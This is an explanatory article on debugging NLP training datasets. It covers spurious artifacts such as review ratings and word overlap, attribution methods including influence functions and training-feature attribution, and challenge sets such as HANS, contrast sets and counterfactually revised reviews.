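# Debugging datasets with difficult validation examples and edited inputs

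## Artifacts, attribution methods and the four-step procedure

Dataset debugging is the search for faults in a machine-learning model's training data. One common fault is a pattern that correlates with the right answer in that data but has nothing to do with the task. A model can learn the pattern, score well on a benchmark, and then fail on inputs where the pattern is missing or occurs with a different answer.

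Film reviews give a simple example. Many researchers train sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative, on reviews from the website IMDB. Some reviewers end with a score, such as "8/10", and a classifier can get those reviews right from the score alone. The *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, which accompanies a 2011 paper by Andrew Maas and colleagues, takes its labels from the reviewers' own star ratings, so a score in the text effectively reveals the label. Reviews rated 4 or less out of 10 are labelled negative, those rated 7 or more are labelled positive, and the labelled set leaves out everything in between.

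The dataset's makers put no film in both the training half and the test half, so that a model would gain little by memorising the names of well-liked films. But numerical scores appear in both halves, so accuracy on the test half doesn't show whether a model relies on them. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) reported signs that a trained classifier relies on these scores.

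### What counts as an artifact

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2022) call such a pattern an artifact and define it by comparing two distributions. D is the distribution the training examples come from, which often reflects rules of thumb for collecting data or the habits of paid online annotators. D* is the distribution one would ideally learn from, which represents the task as intended. A feature is an artifact if its indicator f(x), which is 1 when an input x has the feature and 0 otherwise, correlates with the label y in D but not in D*.

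D* is hypothetical and usually too expensive to sample from, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest imagining well-trained experts who label examples drawn from the inputs the model will receive in use. This stand-in is a little hard to reconcile with the verdict that ratings in film reviews are artifacts. If the model's future inputs are more IMDB reviews, they will also contain ratings that correlate with sentiment. The rating counts as an artifact only if, as the paper assumes in a footnote, the task is to infer sentiment from free text that does not already contain the answer. Whether a feature is an artifact therefore depends partly on how the task is defined, which cannot be determined by counting in the training data.

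A correlation in the data does not show that a particular model uses it. Of two classifiers trained on the same reviews, one may rely on the scores and the other mostly on the adjectives. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore add a model-centred version of the definition. It compares the model's predicted probabilities with the true probabilities of each label under D*, and picks out the cases where they differ because the model exploits the artifact. One can also ask whether the model used the artifact in a single prediction. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents an automated pipeline for finding and testing shortcuts in text classifiers, states, "Statistical association is not evidence of use." Methods that only count how often features and labels occur together detect just the association, whereas attribution methods start from the model.

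Artifacts can also be granular or abstract. A granular artifact is a single discrete unit, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. An abstract artifact is a pattern across the input. The standard example is word overlap in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). In common training sets for this task, hypotheses that repeat the premise's words often follow from it, so a model can learn to predict "implied" from the overlap. A list of suspicious words will not reveal this pattern, because it does not depend on any particular word.

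### Feature attribution

A feature attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the prediction. The parts are tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) in a text and pixels in an image.

The simplest scores use gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. In a linear model the gradient is just the coefficient, and people who debug linear models routinely look at the coefficient times the feature's value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats gradient times input as a reasonable starting point for neural networks on the same grounds. In text models, each token enters the network as a vector, its embedding, so its gradient is also a vector and must be reduced to a single score. Pezeshkpour and colleagues average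 the gradient's entries, which keeps the sign and so separates tokens that push towards the prediction from tokens that push against it. Ross and colleagues sum the absolute values of the entries, which gives only a size.

Plain gradients can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At x = 2, the output of 1 is due entirely to x, yet the gradient is zero. Similarly, the number "8" may have already pushed a confident classifier's output to its maximum, so slightly changing the number has no effect.

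Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x. The score of feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For an image the baseline can be a black picture, and for text it can be an embedding of zeros. In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is exactly the change in the output. This holds in general: the scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

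Even so, the scores depend on the choice of method. Suppose the model's output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the first input, while a rival method based on Shapley values, a rule from economics for sharing out costs, credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but that each set fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance. A high score for "8/10" is therefore a good reason to suspect the rating, but it doesn't measure what would happen if the rating were removed.

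### Instance attribution

Feature attribution explains a prediction using only the input. Instance attribution, also called training data attribution, scores each training example by how much it contributed to a given prediction. The direct way to get this score is to delete the example, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes, which requires thousands of training runs if there are thousands of training examples.

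Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought in an approximation from robust statistics. Instead of deleting a training example z, they ask what would happen to the loss (the model's error) on a test example if z counted slightly more during training. The answer is the influence function:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying ∇L(z) by H⁻¹ gives, up to sign, how the parameters shift when z gets more weight, taking the other training examples into account. The gradient on the left converts that shift into a change in the test loss. If I is negative, giving z more weight lowers the test loss, so z helps. Deleting z from a training set of n examples changes the test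 loss by roughly −I/n.

Other authors flip the sign so that a positive score means the training example supports the prediction, and the two conventions are easy to confuse. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), by Xiaochuang Han, Byron Wallace and Yulia Tsvetkov, uses the flipped sign. In that paper, a positive score means that removing the training example should make the model less confident in its prediction, and a negative score means that removing it should make the model more confident.

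The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss. Neural networks do not meet that assumption, so users usually modify the Hessian, for instance by adding a constant to its diagonal, to make it reliably invertible. Forming and inverting the Hessian also takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n examples and p parameters. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) estimates that storing the full matrix for BERT, a language model that is small by current standards, would take about 12 petabytes. Methods that avoid storing the matrix are also slow. The same paper estimates that scoring 1,821 test sentences would take about six days on a 2015 graphics card, even when the calculation covers only BERT's top five layers.

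Some methods reduce computation by dropping parts of the formula. Leaving out H⁻¹ gives the dot product of the two gradients, which is large when the training example and the test example pull the parameters in the same direction. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the gradients gives their cosine. Without this division, a training example with a high loss, such as a mislabelled one, can rank highest for test examples of every kind because its gradient tends to be long. An even faster method ignores gradients and measures the distance or angle between the two examples' embeddings, the vectors that the network computes just before its final layer. This takes about 0.2 seconds for the same 1,821 sentences.

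These embedding scores need some caution because, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues state in the 2021 comparison, similarity is not guaranteed to reflect influence. Two reviews can have similar embeddings because both discuss war films, even though neither had much effect on how the model learned to judge the other.

### Training-feature attribution

For a test review that ends in "6/10", instance attribution might return a training review that ends in "Rating 8/10". The person debugging the model then has to work out what made that training review influential, and may easily miss the rating if the review is four paragraphs long. Feature attribution can highlight the "6" in the test review but cannot show where the model learned to use it.

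Training-feature attribution (TFA) joins the two. It scores each part of a training example by how much that part accounts for the example's influence on a prediction. In its basic form, TFA takes the influence score and computes its gradient with respect to the training input:

TFA(x; z_test) = ∇ₓ I((x, y), z_test)

where x is the training input and y its label. Koh and Liang had already derived this quantity. They used it mainly to construct small changes to training images that would make a model fail on chosen test images, though they noted that it could also identify the features of a training example most responsible for a prediction. In their 2022 paper Pezeshkpour and colleagues turned it to finding artifacts in text, and combined several feature attribution methods with several kinds of instance attribution. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*,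 carried the idea over to images, with the cosine of the gradients in place of the influence function.

Unlike either of the two methods it combines, TFA can highlight a pattern in the training data that the test input does not contain. For example, a model that has learned that positive reviews include a score may misclassify a positive review without one, and highlighting parts of that review cannot show the missing score.

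Bacha and George include an example small enough to work by hand. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₂. All but one of the training points have the form (x₁, 0), so they give no information about the effect of x₂. The remaining point is (0, c), with label c. The model is ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty of strength λ on large weights, and the test point is (0, t). Let c = 2, t = 3 and λ = 1.

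The fitted weight on the second coordinate is c²/(c² + λ) = 4/5 = 0.8, and the prediction is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The true answer is 3, but the penalty shrinks the prediction. A ridge regression prediction is exactly the sum, over training points, of each point's label times a coefficient. Here the coefficient is the point's second coordinate times t/(c² + λ) = 0.6, so it is zero for every point on the first axis. For the point (0, 2) it is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and multiplying by the label of 2 gives 2.4. Instance attribution therefore assigns the entire prediction to this one training point.

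TFA splits the contribution of that point, the only informative one, into 0 from its first coordinate and 2.4 from its second. The gradient gives the same split. With the fitted matrix held fixed, the gradient of the point's contribution with respect to its own coordinates is (0, 1.2), and multiplying this elementwise by the coordinates (0, 2) gives (0, 2.4).

The example is as favourable as possible, since the model is linear and the sum is exact. Applying the influence function to the same numbers shows how inaccurate the approximation can be. Raising the weight of the point (0, 2) from 1 to 1 + ε raises the prediction by about 0.48ε, so extrapolating to full removal (ε = −1) suggests a fall of 0.48. Refitting without the point lowers the prediction to 0, a fall of 2.4. The influence function still identifies the right training point, but it understates the point's effect by a factor of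 five, because this is the only point that carries any information about x₂. The error matters less for finding artifacts, which depends more on the ranking of training points than on the size of their effects.

Real text produces thousands of scores, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues offer three ways to present them. The first is a heatmap, which colours the tokens in the most and least influential training examples and suits abstract artifacts. The second is an aggregated token list, which takes the highest-scoring token from each of those examples and sorts the tokens by how often they appear. The third trains a simple word-count classifier to distinguish the most influential examples from the least influential, then lists the words with the largest weights.

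### The four-step procedure

The 2022 paper arranges these methods into a procedure:

1. Build a validation set, either from an ordinary held-out split or by deliberately putting together a small number of difficult examples.
2. Apply feature attribution, instance attribution and TFA to the model's predictions on that set.
3. Derive suspected artifacts. For granular ones, pool the top-ranked tokens over all the examples and look for tokens that appear disproportionately often. For abstract ones, read the heatmaps of influential training examples and look for a shared pattern.
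4. Verify each suspicion by manipulating the validation inputs and watching the outputs.

The third step produces a candidate artifact, which is a suspected artifact that somebody has named but not yet tested on the model. A person has to do the naming, because the model's reliance on ratings must be inferred from a list such as "8, 10, 7, great", and a heatmap requires even more interpretation.

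Testing the candidate requires counterfactual edits, which change one suspected feature of an input and leave the rest as unchanged as possible. For the film reviews, one would change "8/10" to "2/10" in an enthusiastic review. The usual summary is the flip rate, the share of edited inputs on which the predicted label changes. Since the prose is still enthusiastic, the correct label under the intended task is still "positive", and a flip suggests that the model relies on the rating. If one instead rewrites the prose as a complaint and keeps the "8/10", the correct label changes, and a prediction that stays the same suggests reliance on the rating. Interpreting a flip rate therefore requires knowing whether the edit changed the correct label.

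Ross and colleagues use a program that searches for any small edit that moves the prediction to a chosen label, and a person then looks for regularities in the edits. This can suggest a candidate artifact, whereas a counterfactual edit starts from one. With either kind of edit, if the edited text reads unnaturally, the prediction may change simply because the input resembles nothing in the training data. If editing the rating in a natural-sounding review changes the prediction, the model responds to the rating, but it may not have learned to do so from these reviews, because a model like BERT has already been trained on a great deal of other text.

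Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the first step the biggest challenge for attribution-based approaches. An ordinary held-out split comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains the same artifact, which mostly leads to correct answers there. A diagnostic validation set is more helpful because its labelled examples are chosen or written to expose what a model relies on, rather than to estimate its average accuracy. The most informative are counter-evidence examples, which have the suspected feature but whose correct label is not the one tied to it, such as a glowing review that ends in "2/10". For word overlap, the 2022 paper gives the premise "The banker is in a tall building" with the hypothesis "the banker is tall", which reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it.

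Both examples are easy to write for someone who already suspects ratings or word overlap. But the procedure is meant to find artifacts that nobody suspects yet, and the paper does not explain how to write examples for those. It proposes, as future work, that annotators might build challenge sets interactively.

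## Theory: what a difficult example can reveal

### Why ordinary test examples hide an artifact

Suppose a collection holds 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. The word "soundtrack" appears in 100 of them, and 95 of those are positive. Mentioning a soundtrack is not praise, so the correlation is probably an artifact of where the reviews came from.

Suppose there are two classifiers. One judges the prose and is right about 95% of the time on reviews of every sort. The other behaves identically, except that it answers "positive" whenever a review contains "soundtrack". On the 100 reviews with the word, the prose classifier makes about 5 errors and the soundtrack classifier makes exactly 5, so their overall accuracy is practically the same. But the soundtrack classifier gets all 5 negative reviews wrong, while the prose classifier should get nearly all of them right and make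 most of its errors on the 95 positive reviews.

Those 5 negative reviews are the counter-evidence examples. In the other 95, the word and the prose nearly always indicate the same label, so the model could have used either to predict it correctly. Feature attribution may still highlight "soundtrack" in a positive review, because it scores contributions to a prediction whether or not the prediction is correct. But it will probably highlight "wonderful" too, and the scores don't show which word would determine the prediction if the two indicated different labels.

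A random split keeps the same proportions on average, so a held-out fifth of the reviews can be expected to contain one counter-evidence example. About a third of the time, it will contain none. Even all five examples are too few to estimate a model's error rate on such reviews. If the model gets three wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. Collecting 100 counter-evidence examples from the same source would take about 40,000 reviews.

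Random splits also overestimate accuracy in general. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared them with new samples from similar sources on seven language tasks, and the random splits consistently underestimated the error. In one task, a classifier built on BERT had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. It made about 80% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but only 45% fewer on new samples of books. Training on short sentences and testing on long ones made the split harder, but still underestimated the error on five of the seven tasks. Artifacts aren't necessarily the cause, since vocabulary and topics also change between samples.

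### The competency argument

If ordinary accuracy can't expose "soundtrack", one could search the training data for words that predict the label too well. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) offer a theory of what "too well" means in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ, where a feature is usually the presence of a word.

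Gardner and colleagues argue that language understanding tasks are competency problems because context can reverse the meaning of any word. Most reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, since it also occurs in negated and sarcastic sentences. They accept that the word is useful to anyone who just wants accurate labels for ordinary reviews. But they want to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment, so they want to remove the clue. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

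They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. Imagine a person who draws reviews from an ideal pool, where each word occurs equally often with both labels. Whenever a negative review contains a certain word, the person throws it back with probability r and draws again. Among the reviews that remain, the share of positive ones, given the word, is

p(positive | word) = 1/(2 − r)

For the share of positive reviews among those that mention a soundtrack to reach 0.95, r must be about 0.947, which means the person discards 90 of every 95 negative reviews that contain the word. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that annotators work this way, only that the result resembles the effect of many known biases. Gathering more data by the same process leaves the share at 0.95. A model can therefore exploit the word on a random test split of any size, and will fail only when the test data come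 from the ideal pool.

To find the words that violate the assumption, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. For "soundtrack", n is 100, p̂ is 0.95 and p₀ is 0.5. The numerator is 0.45 and the denominator is 0.05, so z = 9, which means the observed share is nine standard errors above an even split.

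Some of the many words in a dataset will look suspicious by chance, so the threshold has to be strict. SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, has a vocabulary of about 28,000 words. Gardner and colleagues divided a significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, which gives a threshold of about z = 5. With two labels, a word that occurs 100 times reaches the threshold if at least 75 of those examples share a label. A word that occurs fewer than 25 times can't reach it even if all its examples share a label.

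The statistic measures the strength of the evidence for a correlation, not the strength of the correlation itself. A word that occurs in 10,000 reviews, 5,450 of them positive, also has a z of 9, although a model would gain very little by relying on it. In a large enough dataset, even a slight bias passes the threshold. If r is only 0.1, the share is about 0.526, and roughly 9,000 occurrences are enough. This is why the highest-scoring words for SNLI's "neutral" label include "for" and "to". Earlier work ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which depends only on p̂ in a balanced dataset, so it needed arbitrary cut-offs to exclude words that occur once. Researchers still handle frequency in different ways. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), for example, puts it on a logarithmic scale so that very common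 words don't crowd out negations.

The formula does not depend on a model, so the z of "soundtrack" is 9 for both invented classifiers. A real model may not use even a strong correlation, so Gardner and colleagues tested models separately. For each label, they picked the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave the model each word alone as input. A small language model trained on SNLI assigned the "contradiction" label 12.5 percentage points more probability, on average, for the high-z words than for the low-z words. The gap was 14.7 points for "entailment" and 7.9 for "neutral". On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size, another model showed a gap of only 2.2 points. These are averages over words, and as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

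### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that the competency argument conflates two properties that can occur separately. A word is informative if it correlates with the label. A label is counterfactually invariant to a word if changing the word would not change the correct label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) introduced this second property in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* to formalise the requirement that irrelevant changes to an input should not change a prediction.

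Eisenstein builds a toy language whose sentences consist of a subject, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts positive sentiment, even though replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the sentence's sentiment. This correlation with an invariant label is likely to fail among reviewers with other tastes.

A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Take four equally common descriptions of a pizza: "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing". Changing the verb or the adjective always reverses the sentiment, yet every word has a z of zero, because half of the sentences containing it are positive. This requires the descriptions to be exactly balanced, and Eisenstein concludes that the words in a realistic language would almost never all be uninformative.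 A word must therefore correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but correlation isn't enough. One also needs to know something about the task, for example that a film's cast doesn't determine whether a review is favourable.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a related distinction using two probabilities. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example's correct label would change if one replaced the feature with something else that fits. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" has a high PN but a low PS. The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts "The differential will not grow", and a reader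 couldn't work out the label without knowing whether "not" is there. But adding "not" to an arbitrary pair of sentences does not reliably create a contradiction.

Joshi and colleagues place word overlap in the same group as "not". "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor", but not "The actor paid the guard". A good model has to use information about which words the sentences share, and this is a mistake only if it uses nothing else.

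This affects how one builds a difficult example. One can replace a director's name or "soundtrack" with another word and expect the prediction to stay the same. Replacing "not" should change the prediction, so the same test is useless there. One instead needs examples that keep the feature but have different labels, and creating them means changing other words, which may cause other problems. Joshi and colleagues show the problem with two sets of sentence pairs in which the sentences share many words but one does not imply the other. One set is HANS, a purpose-built test set, and the other comes from ordinary validation data for MNLI, the dataset used to train the models. RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, got 56.2% right on HANS and 93.6% on the MNLI pairs. BERT got 12.9% and 82.5%.

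Both sets test the same artifact, so reliance on overlap alone can't explain the difference. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", and a model may fail because it never learned them. But the higher figures may overstate the models' ability, since ordinary MNLI pairs can contain other clues to the right answer.

The claim that every single-word correlation is spurious is true in one sense. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, and admit that context can modify almost any feature, which makes nearly all of them spurious to some degree. But that doesn't mean a model should ignore the word, as the example of "not" shows. The claim is also a poor way to identify artifacts as Pezeshkpour and colleagues define them. If careful experts labelled a fresh sample of reviews, "amazing" would still correlate with positive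 labels, but "soundtrack" presumably would not. The z-statistic can be high for both words, so telling them apart requires knowledge of film reviews.

Looking only at single words also misses some shortcuts. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can still memorise the pairs, and will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". One could also balance pairs of words, then triples, but once every combination is balanced, the model has nothing left to learn from the data.

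### The circularity problem

A person or program has to propose a feature before anyone can pick out counter-evidence examples for it. The screening step in *UNMASK*, for instance, collects such examples for each suspected feature and checks whether the model predicts the associated label more often on them than on a control group without the feature. Negative reviews that mention a soundtrack are easy to write, but someone who has never suspected the word "soundtrack" has no reason to write them, even though they need those reviews to discover the problem.

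Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, see the same pattern across the field, where researchers typically investigate a spurious correlation only after a test set has captured the failure it causes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call building a useful set their biggest challenge and criticise earlier work for assuming that the artifact was known in advance. But when they tested their own methods on ratings and word overlap, they too used examples chosen because they had the feature.

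Artifacts can sometimes be found or weakened without knowing in advance what they are. Counting words can suggest candidates, although it misses abstract artifacts and produces a long list. Collecting examples from a different source may break an accidental correlation that nobody has named. A third option is to start from the model's mistakes. Gardner and colleagues looked at SNLI examples that a tool called Dataset Cartography classed as "ambiguous", meaning that a model's confidence in the right label had fluctuated during training. Far fewer words passed the z-test in these examples than in a random sample of the same size. Selecting difficult examples can therefore weaken artifacts without identifying them, but an example may be difficult for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

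### Kinds of difficulty

Here are four invented reviews that all mention a soundtrack and all carry the label "negative":

| Review | Why a model might answer "positive" |
|---|---|
| "The soundtrack drowns out the dialogue and I left after an hour." | It relies on "soundtrack" |
| "If you must go, go for the soundtrack, and take a book for the rest." | It can't work out the irony |
| "Lovely soundtrack, thin plot. It passed the time." | Readers themselves disagree |
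| "The soundtrack is gorgeous and so is everything else." | The label is wrong |

All four count as errors, and a program that collects counter-evidence examples by feature and label would accept them all. Only the review about the drowned-out dialogue is good evidence of a shortcut, because a person finds it easy and little else in it would lead the model to answer "positive". The ironic review exposes a real weakness, but the model might fail in the same way if the word were "scenery". An error on the mixed review is weak evidence about the model, and the model is right about the mislabelled one.

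Label errors are especially dangerous because they concentrate among the counter-evidence examples. Suppose all 100 reviews with "soundtrack" were in fact positive, but 5% of the labels were wrong. The data would show 95 positive and 5 negative reviews, as in the original case, but all five apparent counter-evidence examples would be label errors. If a model judged the prose perfectly, its predictions would contradict all five labels, and it would appear to rely on the word "soundtrack".

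If several people independently and readily give an example the label it already has, it is probably neither ambiguous nor mislabelled. To tell whether a model failed because it relied on a suspected word or because the construction is hard, one can replace the word and keep the construction, or test the model on similar sentences that never had the word. One can also pair a positive review with a negative rewrite that keeps the word. A model that relies only on the word must get one of the two wrong, as *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out for spurious correlations in general. If a model fails only on the rewrite, the rewrite's wording may be the cause, so it should be as plain as the original.

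## Difficult examples written or edited by people

Ordinary training data contains few examples that count against treating word overlap as a sign of entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched MNLI's 392,702 training pairs and found only 261 in which all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. In 133 of these, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could classify these 133 pairs correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation while still relying on word overlap for other pairs.

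### HANS: examples built from templates

McCoy and colleagues built the HANS test set around a guess about what models learn from such data. It targets three rules. The second is a special case of the first, and the third is a special case of the second.

| Rule | What the premise is taken to imply | Pair where the rule is right | Pair where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" / "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
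| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" / "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit within it | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" / "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" |

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 10,000 per rule and 30,000 in total.

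They also tried to exclude other reasons for failure. They combined nouns and verbs plausibly, so a model can't solve a pair by detecting an implausible combination, such as a book reading a student. Some pairs depend on a particular use of a verb, such as "believed" followed by a clause. For these, they chose only verbs that appear that way at least 50 times in MNLI. They also made sure that no example for lexical overlap fits one of the narrower rules.

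In HANS, the correct answer is "implied" for half of the pairs and "not implied" for the other half. A model that always answers "not implied" therefore gets 50%, but it would get a perfect score if HANS contained only counter-evidence examples.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN uses a grammatical tree, and BERT had already learned from a large amount of other text. These are their accuracies in percent:

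| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, rule right | Overlap rule wrong | Subsequence rule wrong | Constituent rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

These models are nearly always right when the rule gives the correct answer and nearly always wrong when it doesn't, as one would expect if they followed the rules. A model that guessed would get about 50% on every part. BERT's average over the six parts is about 55%, close to that of guessing, so the average alone doesn't show the difference.

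To check whether the pairs were too hard, McCoy and colleagues also gave a sample to people. Three linguists got 97% right. Online workers got only 76%, compared with the 92% an earlier study reported for workers on MNLI, so HANS is harder for them too. But the workers did about equally well on the two halves (75% and 77%), whereas the models' errors were almost all in one half.

The breakdown by template suggests that BERT did not follow a single simple rule. It got 39% right on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but 0% when the hypothesis just swapped subject and object. Because every pair in HANS has complete word overlap, testing how the models would treat similar sentences without the overlap requires editing the inputs.

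### Contrast sets: small edits by experts

Writing templates requires a hypothesis about the artifact. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that can partly do without one. Experts make small edits to an ordinary test item that change its correct label. In one film review, they replaced "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" with "creates a deep connection" and made a few other edits, changing the label from negative to positive.

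If an expert edits a positive review to make it negative but leaves the word "soundtrack" in place, the result is a counter-evidence example for "soundtrack", even if the expert never suspected the word. This partly avoids the circularity problem, but only if the editor happens to keep the artifact.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, including IMDB reviews, reading comprehension, grammatical parsing and questions about pairs of images. The editors were researchers who knew the datasets well, and in most cases had created them. They listed the abilities each dataset was meant to test and edited items accordingly. For DROP, a reading comprehension dataset that involves numbers, they added reasoning steps, changed words such as "shortest" to "longest", and reordered events. They did not look at a model's output while editing, because that would have biased the examples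 towards that model's weaknesses.

Besides accuracy, they measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets the original item and every edited version right. On pairs of reviews with opposite labels, a model that relies only on features the edit didn't change gives both reviews the same label, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is 0%. Random guessing also gives 50% accuracy, but 25% consistency.

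The scores of the best or nearly best models of the time fell on all ten datasets, by between 4.6 points and 25.7 points (on DROP). The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using items that other members of the team had edited:

| Dataset | Task | Model, original → edited | Model consistency | People, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 → 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 → 93.9 |
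| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 → 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 → 90.3 |
| Quoref | Questions about whom or what a text refers to | 70.5 → 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 → 88.4 |
| ROPES | Applying a described effect to a new situation | 47.7 → 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 → 73.0 |

Gardner and colleagues conclude that people do comparably well on both versions. That holds for the film reviews, but on Quoref people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's fell by 15.1. Nearly half of the model's drop could therefore come from harder or noisier items.

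The parsing result is the clearest sign of a fixed preference. The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser's consistency on such pairs was 17.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing between the two words. It apparently attached the phrase based on the words before it and rarely used the phrase itself.

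For most of the datasets, an edit took one to three minutes on average, or roughly 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Each parsing example took about 15 minutes. At one to three minutes per edit, an expert could write 100 negative versions of positive reviews that mention a soundtrack in two to five hours, instead of searching some 40,000 reviews for them.

### Counterfactually augmented data: edits by online workers

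In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) gave a similar task to workers recruited online, who rewrote 2,500 IMDB reviews. They asked the workers to make the opposite label apply while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. They mainly wanted training data, but the revised texts also work as a test. Revising a review took about five minutes in the pilot studies. Workers earned $0.65 per revision, and the whole project, which also covered sentence pairs from SNLI, cost $10,778.14.

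A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly and 55.7% of revised ones. BERT's accuracy fell less on the revised reviews, but on SNLI it fell by more than 30 points when workers had revised the premise.

The SNLI revisions show how editing can stop an artifact from predicting the label. Hypotheses in SNLI contain enough clues for a classifier to label about 69% of the pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone. Kaushik and colleagues had workers keep each hypothesis and rewrite its premise to fit each of the other two labels. Each hypothesis then appears with all three labels, so it no longer predicts the label by itself. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the original and revised pairs together did little better than chance.

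The film reviews were less well protected. Kaushik and colleagues list changing the rating as one of eight common kinds of edit. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes", and "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". The new rating keeps the review coherent, as the instructions required, but it also still agrees with the label. A classifier that uses only the rating therefore gets both versions right, and the pair doesn't reveal that it ignores the rest of the review.

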